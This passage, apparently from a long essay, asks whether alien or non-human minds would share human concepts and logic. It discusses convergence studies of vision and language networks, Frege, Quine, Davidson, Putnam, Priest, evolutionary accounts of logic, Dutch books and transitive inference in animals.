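3. For each caption, they found the 10 other captions that the language model represented as most similar.
4. They counted how many of the 10 were the same in both lists, and averaged the result.

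Better language models tended to agree more with vision networks. But the highest score was only about 0.16, meaning the two lists shared between one and two neighbours out of 10. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 is strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement.

### Tests of the hypothesis

Later work has questioned both the trend and what the score measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that larger networks can seem more alike by chance. Larger networks represent each item with a longer list of numbers, which raises chance agreement on some measures. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and larger networks have more pairs to choose from.

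To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and recalculated the score many times. They set a threshold that shuffled data rarely exceeds, and then calculated

corrected score = (original score − threshold) ÷ (1 − threshold)

with any negative result counted as zero. Suppose a small network scores 0.28 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.44 with a threshold of 0.30. Both have a corrected score of 0.20, so the large network's apparent advantage disappears.

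In the real data, the correction greatly weakened the trend for measures that compare all the similarities in a space at once. The correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one such measure, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure based on shared neighbours. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which things are near each other, but not on the overall shape of the space.

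That conclusion may depend on the correction. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that correcting the best match among many layers can remove or reverse a trend, because the layers with the most chance agreement set the threshold. When they compared fixed layers, the trend remained after correction in all four families of language models they tested. But when they rescaled the networks' activity differently, the trend at a fixed layer reversed in one family. It is therefore still unclear whether whole similarity spaces are converging.

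Measured agreement between networks also depends on the size of the test set. With only 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have few other vehicles to be matched with, so two networks can agree for lack of better options. With millions of pictures, a vision network might place the photograph nearest to a car in the same pose, while a language model places its caption nearest to one about the same model of car. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the overlap between vision and language networks' 10 nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of networks that handled the same kind of data continued to agree much more closely.

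A list of 10 neighbours is a much finer test among 15 million items than among a thousand. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the test set, the overlap stayed stable. They conclude that vision and language networks agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. Neither longer captions nor stronger language models closed this gap. The researchers compare the networks to animals that each live in their own perceptual world, such as ticks, which respond to warmth, and bats, which respond to echoes.

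Networks may also represent the same things as related but differ in how closely they relate them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) joined all the items in each network's representation space with the shortest possible set of links. The links matched more often among more capable networks, but agreement was much weaker when the links also had to have similar lengths. The paper interprets this as convergence beyond local neighbourhoods. But Shi and colleagues found that nearly nine in ten of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this test mostly repeats the comparison of local neighbourhoods.

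Different training objectives could produce such a pattern by stretching the distances between items. In a simplified mathematical model, Shi and colleagues gave two learners different objectives. With enough examples, the learners almost always ranked the distances among eight test items in the same order, but the sizes of those distances still differed. Real vision and language networks also differ in which pairs they represent as more alike, because allowing any stretch that preserved the order explained only about another 0.1% of the difference between them.

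The vision and language networks all learned from human data, so even strong agreement between them would be weak evidence about aliens. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly studied networks that predict the effects of actions, whose situation would be closer to an animal's. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says researchers don't agree on what the networks would be converging to.

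The results so far fit a modest version of Minsky's view. Networks that learn from different kinds of data share some broad categories, as we would expect if the world makes those categories useful for many purposes. The networks are much less alike in the details, where Minsky expected his sparseness principle to fail.

### Dividing the world differently without error

Even if most minds reach similar concepts, a mind with very different ones might not be mistaken. In *Dividing Reality* (1993), the philosopher Eli Hirsch asked why it is reasonable to divide the world as our words do. He imagined a language with the word "gricular", which applies to anything green or circular, and another word for anything green or not circular. Its speakers can still say that a leaf is green by applying both words to it. They can state the same facts as we can without saying anything false.

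Whether these speakers have different categories from ours depends on what they expect as well as what they say. Suppose one falls ill after eating a green leaf. If it then avoids all gricular (green or circular) food, it will refuse circular slices of red fruit for no good reason. If it avoids only green food, it groups food much as we do, even though its words are strange.

Hirsch also imagined languages that divide objects strangely. In one, a car leaving a garage is described as one object shrinking to nothing at the door while another grows outside it. A vole could divide a fox the same way, into an "infox" that exists only inside a bush and an "outfox" that exists only in the open. The vole could still predict an attack if it knew that an outfox grows wherever an infox shrinks.

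This vole would need extra rules, however. If the infox is hungry, lame or heading north, the vole has to infer that the outfox will be too. It would also need similar rules for every other kind of animal and every kind of boundary. A vole that thinks of one lasting fox can make all these inferences from a single assumption. Minsky's economics argument therefore gives a reason to expect most minds that have to track moving things to share the concept of a lasting object.

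Someone who grew up with the strange words could reply that "infox" is simple and "fox" is complicated, just as grue seems simple to someone who starts with grue. But an animal needs energy and brain tissue to form its expectations, and how much it needs depends on how its brain is built, not on how anyone describes the expectations. A very different brain might therefore need less of both for different concepts. Hirsch considered answers based on economy but thought a better one would come from the structure of the propositions that sentences express.

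Hirsch and Minsky could both be right, because Hirsch asks which ways of dividing the world are reasonable, while Minsky asks which ones are likely to evolve.

In *Alien Structure* (2024), the philosopher Matti Eklund asks whether there could be languages whose basic structure is unlike ours, and whether one of them might represent reality better than any human language does. For example, a language might not describe the world by naming things and saying what they are like. "It is raining" gives a rough idea of this, since "it" doesn't name anything. Minsky thought people put an "it" in such sentences because their minds look for a cause behind every change. He expected aliens to have something like nouns and verbs too.

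A vole could escape a fox by registering only that "it is foxing by the bush" and running, without any idea of a particular fox. But if a lame fox returned to the bush every evening, the vole would have to connect tonight's foxing with last night's to use what it had learned about the limp. That would require something very close to the idea of a single fox that persists from one night to the next.

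## Whether a mind without our logic is possible

The speakers Hirsch imagined, who use words like "gricular", still reason as we do. If they think a leaf is gricular, they don't also think it isn't. A mind could differ from ours more deeply by rejecting a basic law of logic, such as the law of non-contradiction, under which a statement and its negation are never both true.

### Frege's logical aliens

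In the preface to his *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), the German logician Gottlob Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought contradict ours. He was attacking psychologism, the view that the laws of logic describe how human minds happen to work. If psychologism were right, we could say only that their laws hold for them and ours for us, whereas Frege would have called their thinking an "unknown kind of madness".

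Some philosophers take Frege to mean that beings who reject a law of logic think, but very badly. They can point out that he thought we could suppose such beings exist, as long as we don't suppose they are right. Others take him to mean that these beings don't think at all. Frege did mention the opinion that anyone who discards the law that each thing is the same as itself (the law of identity) must eventually stop making judgments altogether. But he said he neither disputed nor endorsed it.

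On the second reading, nothing illogical counts as thinking. This is awkward because logic then can't be a standard that thinkers sometimes fail to meet. One solution is to require only that thinkers acknowledge the laws of logic, even if they sometimes break them. Similarly, someone who moves a knight wrongly is still playing chess if they accept the correction, but someone who moves the pieces anywhere and sees nothing to correct isn't playing chess.

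Conant (1991), in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, finds a stronger argument in Frege's attack on psychologism. In steps, it is roughly this:

1. Two judgements conflict only if they can't both be true.
2. To hold that they can't both be true is already to rely on logic.
3. Anyone who thinks that the aliens' judgements conflict with ours is therefore applying logic to both.
4. Without logic, the aliens' noises merely differ from ours, as the moos of two cows differ.
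5. So there is no way to describe the aliens as disagreeing with us from a position outside logic.

This works well against psychologism, but it doesn't rule out the aliens. We can apply our own logic to their judgements, find that they conflict with ours, and conclude that the aliens are wrong. *Logical Aliens?* (2022) defends this position, arguing that the basic laws of logic hold independently of us.

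Conant himself concludes, more radically, that if the words "illogical thought" don't describe anything, then the sentence "illogical thought is impossible" doesn't exclude anything either. On this view, Frege has helped us see that we never had a clear idea of an illogical mind, rather than describing such a mind and showing that it can't exist.

René Descartes thought that our failure to conceive of something was a poor guide to what is possible. As Conant recounts, Descartes believed that God could have made contradictory statements true together, and that we can't conceive of this only because of how God made our minds. He compared such truths to a mountain, which we can touch but can't put our arms around. One could similarly argue that the limits of human thought reflect how natural selection shaped human brains. This argument weakens one reason for denying that contradictory statements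 could be true together, but it gives no positive reason to believe that they could be.

### Behaving logically, following a rule and stating it

Whether a mind has our logic depends partly on what "having" it means. A vending machine that releases a drink only when someone has paid and pressed a button conforms to the logic of "and", but it doesn't follow a logical rule, because nothing in it treats a wrong result as a mistake. A child who knows that the shop shuts on Sundays and that today is Sunday, and so doesn't go, may be following the rule logicians call *modus ponens*, which allows us to infer "q" from "if p then q" and "p", even if the child can't state it.

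Stating a rule can't replace following it. In an 1895 dialogue by the logician Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts the premises of a simple argument but won't draw the conclusion. Achilles adds the premise that if the first premises are true, then the conclusion is too. The tortoise accepts this but still won't draw the conclusion, so Achilles has to add another premise, and so on without end. Frege wrote his rules of inference in ordinary prose. Conant explains that Frege thought the formulas of his system could not express these rules, because the whole system depended on them.

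A mind that can't state our logic is possible, since most people have never tried to state it. A mind could also state one logic and follow another. For example, a philosopher might deny the law of non-contradiction in print and still complain when a reviewer attributes the opposite view to her. It is harder to say whether there could be a mind that doesn't follow our logic and whose behaviour doesn't fit it either.

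### A speaker who accepts a contradiction

Suppose a linguist is learning an unknown language and has decided that *ba* means "and" and *mu* means "not". She forms a sentence that should mean "it is raining and it is not raining", and a speaker of the language agrees with it.

Quine thought that a linguist should suspect her translation if it makes speakers seem illogical. He was responding to the idea that some peoples are "prelogical", which the French philosopher Lucien Lévy-Bruhl had popularized. In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine proposed tests for logical words that depend only on when speakers agree or disagree. Adding "not" to a short sentence should turn agreement into disagreement, and the reverse. Speakers should agree with two sentences joined by "and" exactly when they agree with each.

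Agreeing with "p and not p" means agreeing with both "p" and "not p", and agreeing with "not p" means disagreeing with "p". No one can both agree and disagree with "p", so if the speaker does agree with the whole sentence, *ba* or *mu* has failed the test for the meaning she gave it.

But mistranslation is not the only possible explanation, and the linguist can check several others.

| Possible explanation | What the linguist could check |
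|---|---|
| *Ba* means "or" | Does the speaker also agree when only one of the joined sentences is true? |
| The speaker means "in one sense yes, in another no" | Does the agreement stop when she makes the sense, time and place exact? |
| Drizzle is a borderline case of rain | Does the speaker still agree in a downpour? |
| The speaker has made a slip | Does the speaker take it back when she repeats the two halves separately? |
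| The sentence is a joke, a ritual or a courtesy | Does the speaker act on it, or say it only on certain occasions? |
| The speaker believes a contradiction | Does the agreement survive all these checks, and can the speaker defend it? |

English speakers also sometimes accept sentences that seem to contradict themselves. In a 2011 study by Sam Alxatib and Francis Jeffry Pelletier, people saw a picture of five men of different heights, and nearly half judged it true that a man of 5 feet 11 inches was "tall and not tall". They were probably not rejecting a law of logic, because far fewer people accept such sentences about men who are clearly tall or clearly short.

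The *principle of charity* is the policy of preferring translations that make speakers sensible. It can mean never translating someone as denying basic logic, or almost never doing so. Only the weaker version fits the rest of Quine's philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that we could have reasons to give up even sentences that seem true by meaning alone, and that these could be the same kind of reasons we have for revising any other part of a theory. If people can rationally revise a law of logic, a translator may meet someone who has revised one.

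Charity then works like a prior. Suppose the linguist thought beforehand that there was a 5% chance that she had misunderstood *ba* or *mu*, and a 0.01% chance that the speaker accepted contradictions about rain. If these are the only two explanations and both predict the speaker's answer equally well, the odds are 500 to 1 that she has made a mistake. If she then runs three independent checks, and each result is ten times as probable if her translation is right as if it is wrong, the odds become 2 to 1 that the speaker accepts the contradiction. Had she started from a probability of zero, no number of checks could have changed her mind, so her refusal to attribute a contradiction would not be evidence about the speaker.

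### Davidson on conceptual schemes

The American philosopher Donald Davidson used charity to attack the idea of minds with wholly different concepts. Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argues roughly as follows:

1. If two minds have different conceptual schemes, it is impossible to translate the language of one into the language of the other.
2. To call something we can't translate a conceptual scheme, we need another reason to think it is one. The usual suggestion is that it organises the world or experience, or that it fits them.
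3. Organising requires separate things to organise. One can tidy the shoes and shirts in a closet, but not the closet itself apart from its contents. A language that sorts things we can already pick out must be quite like ours.
4. For a theory to fit all possible evidence is just for it to be true.
5. A wholly different scheme would therefore be one that is largely true but impossible to translate.
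6. We have no grasp of what it is for a sentence in another language to be true that doesn't involve translating it.
7. So we can make no sense of a wholly different scheme.

Charity matters most when translation only partly succeeds. If a friend watches a ketch sail past and calls it a yawl (both are two-masted boats), he may have misjudged where the smaller mast stands. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he probably uses the word "yawl" differently from us. We can separate his beliefs from his meanings only by assuming that he is right about most other things. Davidson concludes that charity "is forced on us" if we want to understand anyone, though he allows for errors that we can explain. He also denies having shown that all speakers share one scheme, because he thinks that claim makes no more sense than the claim that their schemes differ.

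The sixth step is the weakest. Davidson considers someone who can translate Saturnian into English and hears from a Saturnian that Plutonian is also a language, though nobody can translate it into English. He replies that we would have to ask how we knew the Saturnian was translating Plutonian, and whether we had understood the Saturnian correctly. I think he demands too much certainty. If Saturnians regularly sent orders to Pluto and got back what they had told us they wanted, we would have good evidence that Plutonian was a language, even if we didn't understand a word of it.

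The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in 1986 that there can be things that a mind is unable to understand. He imagined people whose mental development permanently stops at age nine. They could not understand the theory of relativity, and if one of them used Davidson's argument to conclude that nobody could have thoughts that the group couldn't understand, he would be wrong. Some other species might likewise have thoughts that we can't understand.

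Nagel's example makes it likely that there could be concepts we will never have. It is weaker evidence for minds with a contrary logic, because physicists who understand relativity and children who don't can agree that a box is not both empty and full. So a mind may be able to think far more than we can without contradicting what we think.

### Putnam's minimal principle

The philosopher Hilary Putnam once agreed with Quine that it might be rational to give up any statement. In *There Is at Least One A Priori Truth*, Putnam (1978) proposes an exception, the *Minimal Principle of Contradiction*: not every statement is both true and false. He calls it a priori, meaning that it would never be rational to give it up. The principle is far weaker than the ordinary law that no statement is both true and false, since a single statement that isn't both is enough to make it true.

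His argument starts with geometry. Before general relativity, most people could not imagine evidence against Euclid's geometry as a description of space. They were wrong because they could not foresee the theory that would replace it. So perhaps a future physicist will also surprise us with a theory in which every statement is both true and false.

Putnam replies that we already know this theory would consist of every statement together with its negation. It would predict that your hand has five fingers, that it has seven, and that it has neither number. In his example, he predicts the colour of a sheet of paper in a box. If he predicts a shade of red nobody has seen before, we can't picture it, but we could recognise that he was right. But if he predicts that the paper will be red all over and also not red, in exactly the same sense, we know that nothing we find could make this true.

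He also denies that the principle is true by convention, as a rule for using "true" and "false". If every statement were both true and false, "this is true by convention" would be false as well as true, so no convention could make the principle true unless it was already true.

In a note of February 1977, printed with the paper, Putnam withdrew his conclusion because people might give up the principle by abandoning the ordinary concepts of truth and falsity instead of by accepting its opposite. Intuitionist mathematicians, for example, replace truth with proof. In a second note that December, he largely took back the withdrawal. He argued that even if people could abandon those concepts, they could not rationally give up a conditional version of the principle: if the concepts of truth and falsity don't have to be abandoned, then not every statement is both true and false. He also argued that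 it could not be rational to adopt what he called the *Absolutely Inconsistent Rule*, which lets one infer any statement from any premises, or from none.

I find the second note convincing about what would be rational, but a mind that adopted the rule irrationally might still exist. It would then accept both "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is not safe", and the same for every other bridge, so its beliefs would give it no more reason to cross than to stay. We could learn nothing about it from hearing that it believed something. It would be hard to justify calling these states beliefs.

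### True contradictions

The philosopher Graham Priest accepts Putnam's minimal principle but rejects the ordinary understanding of the law of non-contradiction. In *In Contradiction* (1987), he argued that some contradictions are true. His best-known example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is false". If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. Priest concludes that the sentence is both true and false.

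The standard objection is that one contradiction would bring in every other statement. In classical logic, the steps are:

1. The liar sentence is true, and it is not true.
2. So the liar sentence is true.
3. So either the liar sentence is true or the moon is made of cheese.
4. But the liar sentence is not true.
5. So the moon is made of cheese.

Priest rejects the last step. It normally works because ruling out one option leaves only the other. Here the first option is both true and false, so it can make line 3 true whether or not the claim about the moon is true. In his logic, a statement can be true, false or both, and an inference is valid if it never leads from premises that are true, or both true and false, to a conclusion that is only false. The step from line 1 to line 2 passes this test, but the step to line 5 does not. Priest can still reason in the usual way about bridges and rain,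 where he doesn't expect contradictions.

Priest's logic also shows that someone can state a law without following it. If p is both true and false, then "p and not p" is both true and false, and so is its negation, "not both p and not p". The negation is therefore at least true in every case, so Priest can sincerely state the law of non-contradiction and still assert some contradictions.

Quine replied that logicians who accept some contradictions change the subject, because a word that lets "p" and "not p" be true together no longer means "not". Priest can answer that his "not" behaves like everyone else's in almost every sentence, and that whether it ever allows both to be true is the very point in dispute. It is harder to explain how he can tell someone they are wrong, since saying "not p" doesn't rule out p for him. His answer is that *rejecting* a claim is different from accepting its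 negation, and that nobody can accept and reject the same claim at once. A mind like his therefore still needs exclusion, but between attitudes instead of between statements.

### How many inferences a mind must make

The principle of charity is implausible if it requires people to be consistent. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that 85% of a group of students thought Linda, a woman described as outspoken and concerned about social justice, was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The philosopher Stephen Stich used such findings to argue that the principle is too strict, since we understand what these people believe and can see that they reason badly. The findings are less of a problem for Davidson, who asks only that people be right in most matters.

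Stich also developed a deeper objection in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). We describe someone's beliefs by comparing them with states we could be in ourselves. If a creature is too unlike us, the comparison fails, and we can't say what it believes. This is a limit of our way of describing minds, and the creature might still have inner states that guide what it does, perhaps better than our beliefs guide us.

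In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak argued that a creature with beliefs must make some of the sound inferences that would be useful to it, but need not make all of them, and must sometimes remove inconsistencies from its beliefs. No physical mind could make every useful inference and remove every inconsistency. Using truth tables to test whether *n* independent beliefs are consistent can require checking 2ⁿ combinations. Cherniak calculated that even if a computer checked each combination in the time light takes to cross a proton, testing 138 beliefs would take longer than the age of the universe.

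A mind that fails to notice a contradiction may therefore just be finite. But the requirement to make "some inferences" is vague, and two creatures could meet it with different ones. Suppose both believe that if it has rained, the ford is flooded. The first infers from rain that the ford is flooded, but never infers from an unflooded ford that it hasn't rained. The second makes only the latter inference. People are somewhat like the first creature, since nearly everyone finds the inference from rain to flooding easy and many fail to make the other one.

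Two creatures could share every belief about a river ford but find different inferences obvious, so each would think the other strangely slow. Neither would draw a conclusion that our logic forbids. A translator who expected both to find the same ones obvious might think one of them was denying logic when it had only failed to draw an inference.

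## How much logic survival and action require

The two creatures at the ford each missed an inference, but either might still live a long life. Missing other inferences would be more dangerous. Suppose an animal knows that a predator is in one of two groves and sees that the first is empty. If it fails to infer that the predator is in the second, it may walk in. The philosopher Joshua Schechter gives this example in *Could Evolution Explain Our Reliability about Logic?*, where he argues that natural selection could have favoured sound reasoning.

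The question of why animals reason in ways that fit logic is easily confused with the question of what makes the truths of logic true. *The philosophy of logic* (Maddy, 2012) surveys the many answers philosophers have given to the second question.

### Logic as a branch of biology

William Cooper, of the University of California, Berkeley, thinks that biology answers both questions. In *The Biology of Logic* (2001), he suspects that people who study reasoning are mistaken to treat logic as the fixed point to which evolving animals must adapt, much as Ptolemy was mistaken to put a motionless earth at the centre of the heavens. Cooper puts evolution at the centre instead. He calls his position radical reductionism and sums it up, in *Radical Reductionism in Logic* (2001), as the claim that "biology is all there is to logic".

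Flight shows how unusual this is. To explain how birds fly, we need aerodynamics as well as an account of how wings evolved. Miller (2009), in *Logic as the Outcome of an Evolutionary Process*, quotes Cooper's view that reasoning needs only the second kind of theory, because the laws of logic follow from the laws of evolution. Cooper's argument has roughly these steps:

1. Biology shows which combinations of body and behaviour leave the most offspring in an uncertain environment.
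2. As environments became more complicated, selection favoured animals that could weigh the possible results of each act by their probabilities.
3. A theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954 shows that any creature whose preferences meet certain conditions acts as if it had probabilities.
4. Deductive logic is the part of probability theory that deals with near certainty. A conclusion follows from some premises if we can make it as probable as we like by making the premises probable enough.
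5. Mathematics follows from deductive logic.

Miller, who rejects nearly all of this, objects that the fourth step is circular because the usual axioms of probability already assume the logic of "and", "or" and "not" that the step is meant to produce. The fifth step needs extra axioms, such as one stating that there are infinitely many things, and Cooper doesn't derive them. Miller also thinks the second step is make-believe, since he doubts that animals or sensible people decide by weighing subjective probabilities.

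Cooper admits that some acceptable evolutionary models lead to non-classical logics. He had already argued in *How evolutionary biology challenges the classical theory of rational choice* (1989) that the fittest behaviour sometimes breaks the rules of standard decision theory. But an animal can thrive while breaking such a rule without making any contradiction true, and a biologist uses ordinary logic and arithmetic to work out that it thrives. Cooper's theory explains why animals conform to logic more convincingly than it explains why logic is correct.

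The fourth step does contain a useful lesson for animals that are never quite certain. In strict logic, joining two truths with "and" always gives another truth, but joining many beliefs that are each nearly certain can give one that is probably false. Suppose a vole is 99% sure, for each of 100 bushes, that no fox is hiding there. If the bushes are independent, the chance that all 100 are safe is only about 37%.

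### Objects with properties

The philosopher Penelope Maddy thinks logic describes a structure in the world. In *Psychology and the A Priori Sciences*, she starts from ordinary things such as stones, apples and cats, which hold together, have properties, and stand in relations to one another. They also depend on one another, as when a coin is on the floor because the cat pushed it off the table. Wherever the world has this structure, a *rudimentary logic* is reliable. For example, if an apple is either red or green, and it isn't red, it must be green.

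Maddy expects selection to have made animals sensitive to this structure, and she finds signs of this sensitivity in infants. In one kind of experiment, 10-month-olds saw a series of items in which three features always went together. They later treated a new mixture of those features as just as novel as an item with all new features. They had noticed which features belonged together, which is roughly what "and" expresses. In another kind of experiment, infants who had grown used to seeing cats or horses found a dog novel.

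These infants may not represent "and" or "or" at all. Maddy illustrates this by comparing a slide rule with a computer. Both can multiply by adding logarithms, but the computer can contain an explicit rule for doing so, while the slide rule works only because of how its marks are spaced. Maddy leaves it to psychologists and neuroscientists to determine whether infants are more like the computer or the slide rule.

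### A mind formed at the quantum scale

Maddy's logic depends on conditions that she thinks fail for very small things. Electrons don't move as bounded units along continuous paths, and it is unclear in what sense they have properties such as position. The *distributive law* also seems to break down. It lets us go from "the apple is ripe, and it is red or green" to "the apple is ripe and red, or it is ripe and green".

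An electron has a property called spin. A physicist who measures it along a vertical axis always gets "up" or "down", and along a horizontal axis always gets "left" or "right". No electron is ever in a state that makes both results certain in advance. In 1936 Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proposed a logic for such cases, in which a statement is true of an electron only if its state guarantees the result. Take an electron that is certain to give "up":

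- "Up, and left or right" is true, because a horizontal measurement always gives one or the other.
- "Up and left" is false, because no state guarantees both.
- "Up and right" is false for the same reason.
- "Up and left, or up and right" is therefore false, although the distributive law says it should be true.

This probably doesn't refute the law. In the first line, "left or right" is true of an electron even though neither "left" nor "right" is, so this "or" isn't the one we use for apples. Hilary Putnam once hoped that changing classical logic would solve the puzzles of quantum mechanics, but he had given up the idea some forty years later, according to Maudlin's *The Labyrinth of Quantum Logic*. Some versions of quantum mechanics also give particles definite positions at all times, and these don't change classical logic. Maddy's more cautious claim survives this criticism, since rudimentary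 logic doesn't cover things that may lack definite properties.

A mind that lived among electrons would need different expectations. Suppose 1% of the electrons fired at a barrier reach a certain spot when only the left slit is open, and 1% reach it when only the right slit is open. Someone who assumed that each electron goes through one slit or the other would expect 2% to reach it when both are open. At some spots the true figure is close to zero, because the two possibilities cancel out. This mind would have to allow for such canceling, which no animal needs to do when it searches for a predator in two groves.

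But natural selection couldn't have produced such a mind from quantum states alone. Selection needs inherited variants, and in 1982 physicists proved that nothing can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state. Inheritance therefore needs states that a copying process can reliably tell apart, and ordinary logic works for those. The creature's detectors must also have either fired or not fired by the time it acts. So anything that selection has shaped lives at least partly in a world that meets Maddy's conditions, even if most of its surroundings don't.

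### From predators to geometry

Even in a world of solid objects, selection can only have acted on our ancestors' reasoning about a few subjects. Our ancestors gained from reasoning well about danger, food, mates and shelter, but not about algebraic geometry or the geology of Mars. They needed to handle simple statements rather than very complicated ones, and they needed rules that worked in the actual world, while the rules of logic seem to work in any possible world. Schechter himself therefore asks why people are reliable about logic so far beyond everyday need.

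He answers that the wider reliability is a by-product. Selection favoured rules that were accurate about important subjects and easy to store and use. A rule such as "one or the other, not the first, so the second" is about as simple as a rule can be. A version that worked for predators but failed for planets would need an extra condition, which would make it more complicated and no more useful.

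The same need to save resources explains why a mind would have a concept of "or" at all. Schechter points out that a creature could get by with special concepts such as "blue-or-green". With 20 simple concepts, though, it would need 190 of these just to cover every pair, and over a million to cover every combination. A single general "or" can replace them all.

Schechter also has to explain what an animal gains from deduction, since a valid conclusion contains no information that wasn't already in the premises. Someone may believe that there is water either here or over there, and also that there is none here, but they won't walk over there until they put the two beliefs together. Deduction turns information into a form that the animal can act on. Schechter suggests that this was most valuable in long-term planning, where mistakes have serious consequences and there is time to think slowly.

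This is a good answer if the choice is between a general rule and a general rule with exceptions, but an animal might have neither. It could have a way of searching places that lets it switch to the second grove when the first is empty, without reasoning the same way about colours or companions. Such a habit needs no extra condition, because it was never general. Schechter allows that culture, language or teaching may have contributed much to our general rules, and offers his account only as one plausible possibility. If culture did spread these rules, selection explains less about human logic than he suggests, and a species without our culture might never have acquired them.

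### Degrees of belief that add up

When animals are uncertain, consistency applies to their degrees of belief. Suppose a creature gives rain a 60% chance and no rain a 60% chance. It should be willing to pay 0.6 units for a bet that returns 1 unit if it rains, and the same for a bet that returns 1 unit if it doesn't. If it buys both, it pays 1.2 units and gets back 1, whatever the weather. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*.

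A creature that gave each possibility 40% would be no better off. An exploiter could buy both bets from it for 0.8 and collect 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the general result that if a creature's prices break the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees it a loss. In 1955, the mathematicians John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman separately showed that prices that obey the axioms avoid such a guaranteed loss, at least for a limited range of bets.

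To conclude from this that every creature should have consistent degrees of belief, we have to assume several things:

- The creature's degrees of belief determine the prices it will accept.
- It judges each bet separately, and doesn't notice that the whole set must lose.
- Someone offers it the losing combination.
- It can't or won't refuse.

The encyclopedia raises problems for most of these. A creature may never meet a bookmaker, and if it does, it can decline to bet. The bookmaker could also take the other side of every bet, which would guarantee the inconsistent creature a profit. And a small inconsistency does little damage. In the encyclopedia's supplement on Bayesian epistemology, someone who gives 51% to a claim and 51% to its denial loses only two cents on a pair of one-dollar bets.

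Inconsistent probabilities can occasionally guarantee a loss even without a bookmaker to exploit them. Suppose a vole can dig a drain, which is worth 1 unit if it rains, and store roots, which are worth 1 unit if it doesn't. A vole that assigns a 60% probability to rain and 60% to no rain will do both jobs if each uses 0.55 units, so it uses 1.1 units to gain 1. If each job uses 0.4 units, doing both brings a net gain. If each uses 0.7, the vole does neither. When both jobs use the same amount, a loss is guaranteed only if that amount is between 0.5 and 0.6 units.

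Inconsistent estimates are also less accurate than they could be, even if nobody bets. A common way to score estimates is to square each error and add the results, so a lower score is better. Estimates of 60% for rain and 60% for no rain score 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains, while estimates of 50% and 50% always score 0.5. But the difference is only 0.02, so selection would remove the inconsistency very slowly, if it affected survival at all.

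### Preferences that go in a circle

A *money pump* is the corresponding trap for preferences. Suppose a bird prefers a worm to a berry, a berry to a seed and a seed to a worm, and will give up 0.1 units of food to exchange any item for one it prefers. If it starts with a seed, it swaps the seed for a berry, the berry for a worm and the worm for a seed. It then has a seed again and 0.3 units less food. Donald Davidson and two colleagues described a trap of this kind in 1955.

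The trap works only if the bird's preferences stay the same, the bird doesn't look ahead, and someone keeps offering the right trades. Wild birds have few trading partners, and once a bird has eaten the worm it can't swap it for anything. Real animals do sometimes have preferences that can't be ranked consistently. In 2001 Thomas Waite reported that grey jays preferred one raisin a short way into a tube to two raisins further in, and two raisins to three even further in, but did not prefer the one raisin to the three.

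Circular choices can even be the best ones. Suppose two birds each feed in a different patch for a day, and the one that finds more food wins a nest site. Each patch has three equally likely yields, independent of the other patches' yields.

| Patch | Possible yields | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 or 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6 or 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5 or 7 | 5 |

Patch A yields more than B in five of the nine possible combinations, and the same is true of B over C and C over A. If its rival takes the patch it leaves, a bird should therefore choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. It would be hard to turn this bird into a money pump, because having A while its rival has B is a different outcome from having A while its rival has C. The money pump argument assumes that an option is worth the same whatever the alternative was, which is often false in a contest.

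### Ranking rivals

Several animals behave as if they could reason that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, which psychologists call *transitive inference*. In 2007 Logan Grosenick, Tricia Clement and Russell Fernald let eight male cichlid fish watch staged fights between five rivals, in which A beat B, B beat C, C beat D, and D beat E. When the watchers could then choose between two rivals they had never seen fight each other, they spent more time near the weaker one (E rather than A, and D rather than B).

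The choice between B and D matters most, because A had always won and E had always lost, while B and D had each won against one rival and lost to another. Elizabeth Tibbetts and colleagues tested this choice in paper wasps in 2019, using five colours in place of the five fish. In each pair of neighbouring colours, one gave the wasp a mild electric shock. When first given B and D together, wasps of two species chose B, which was nearer the safe end of the series, about two thirds of the time. Honeybees failed a similar test in 2004, preferring A to E but choosing between B and D at random.

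An animal can pass these tests without any rule about "if". Suppose a fish keeps a score for each rival, starting at zero. A win adds 1 point and a loss subtracts 1, but both changes are halved if the winner already had the higher score. The fish updates its scores after watching each set of four fights.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one set | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| After two sets | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

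After two sets, B scores higher than D, though the fish has never compared them. Like the slide rule, the scores produce the right answer because of how they are arranged. They also make circular preferences impossible, because numbers on a line run in order from lowest to highest.

However, whether the answer is right also depends on the relation. "Taller than" is always transitive, but "beats" isn't always. Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively found in 1996 that among side-blotched lizards in California, orange-throated males can take over from blue-throated ones, blue from yellow, and yellow from orange. A lizard that ranked the three colours on one scale would be wrong about at least one pair.

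### Reasoning by elimination

Schechter's animal with the two groves reasons by elimination, which seems closer to real logic. In the simplest test of this, an experimenter hides food in one of two cups and shows the animal that one is empty. Many animals then choose the other cup, but they might just be avoiding the empty one.

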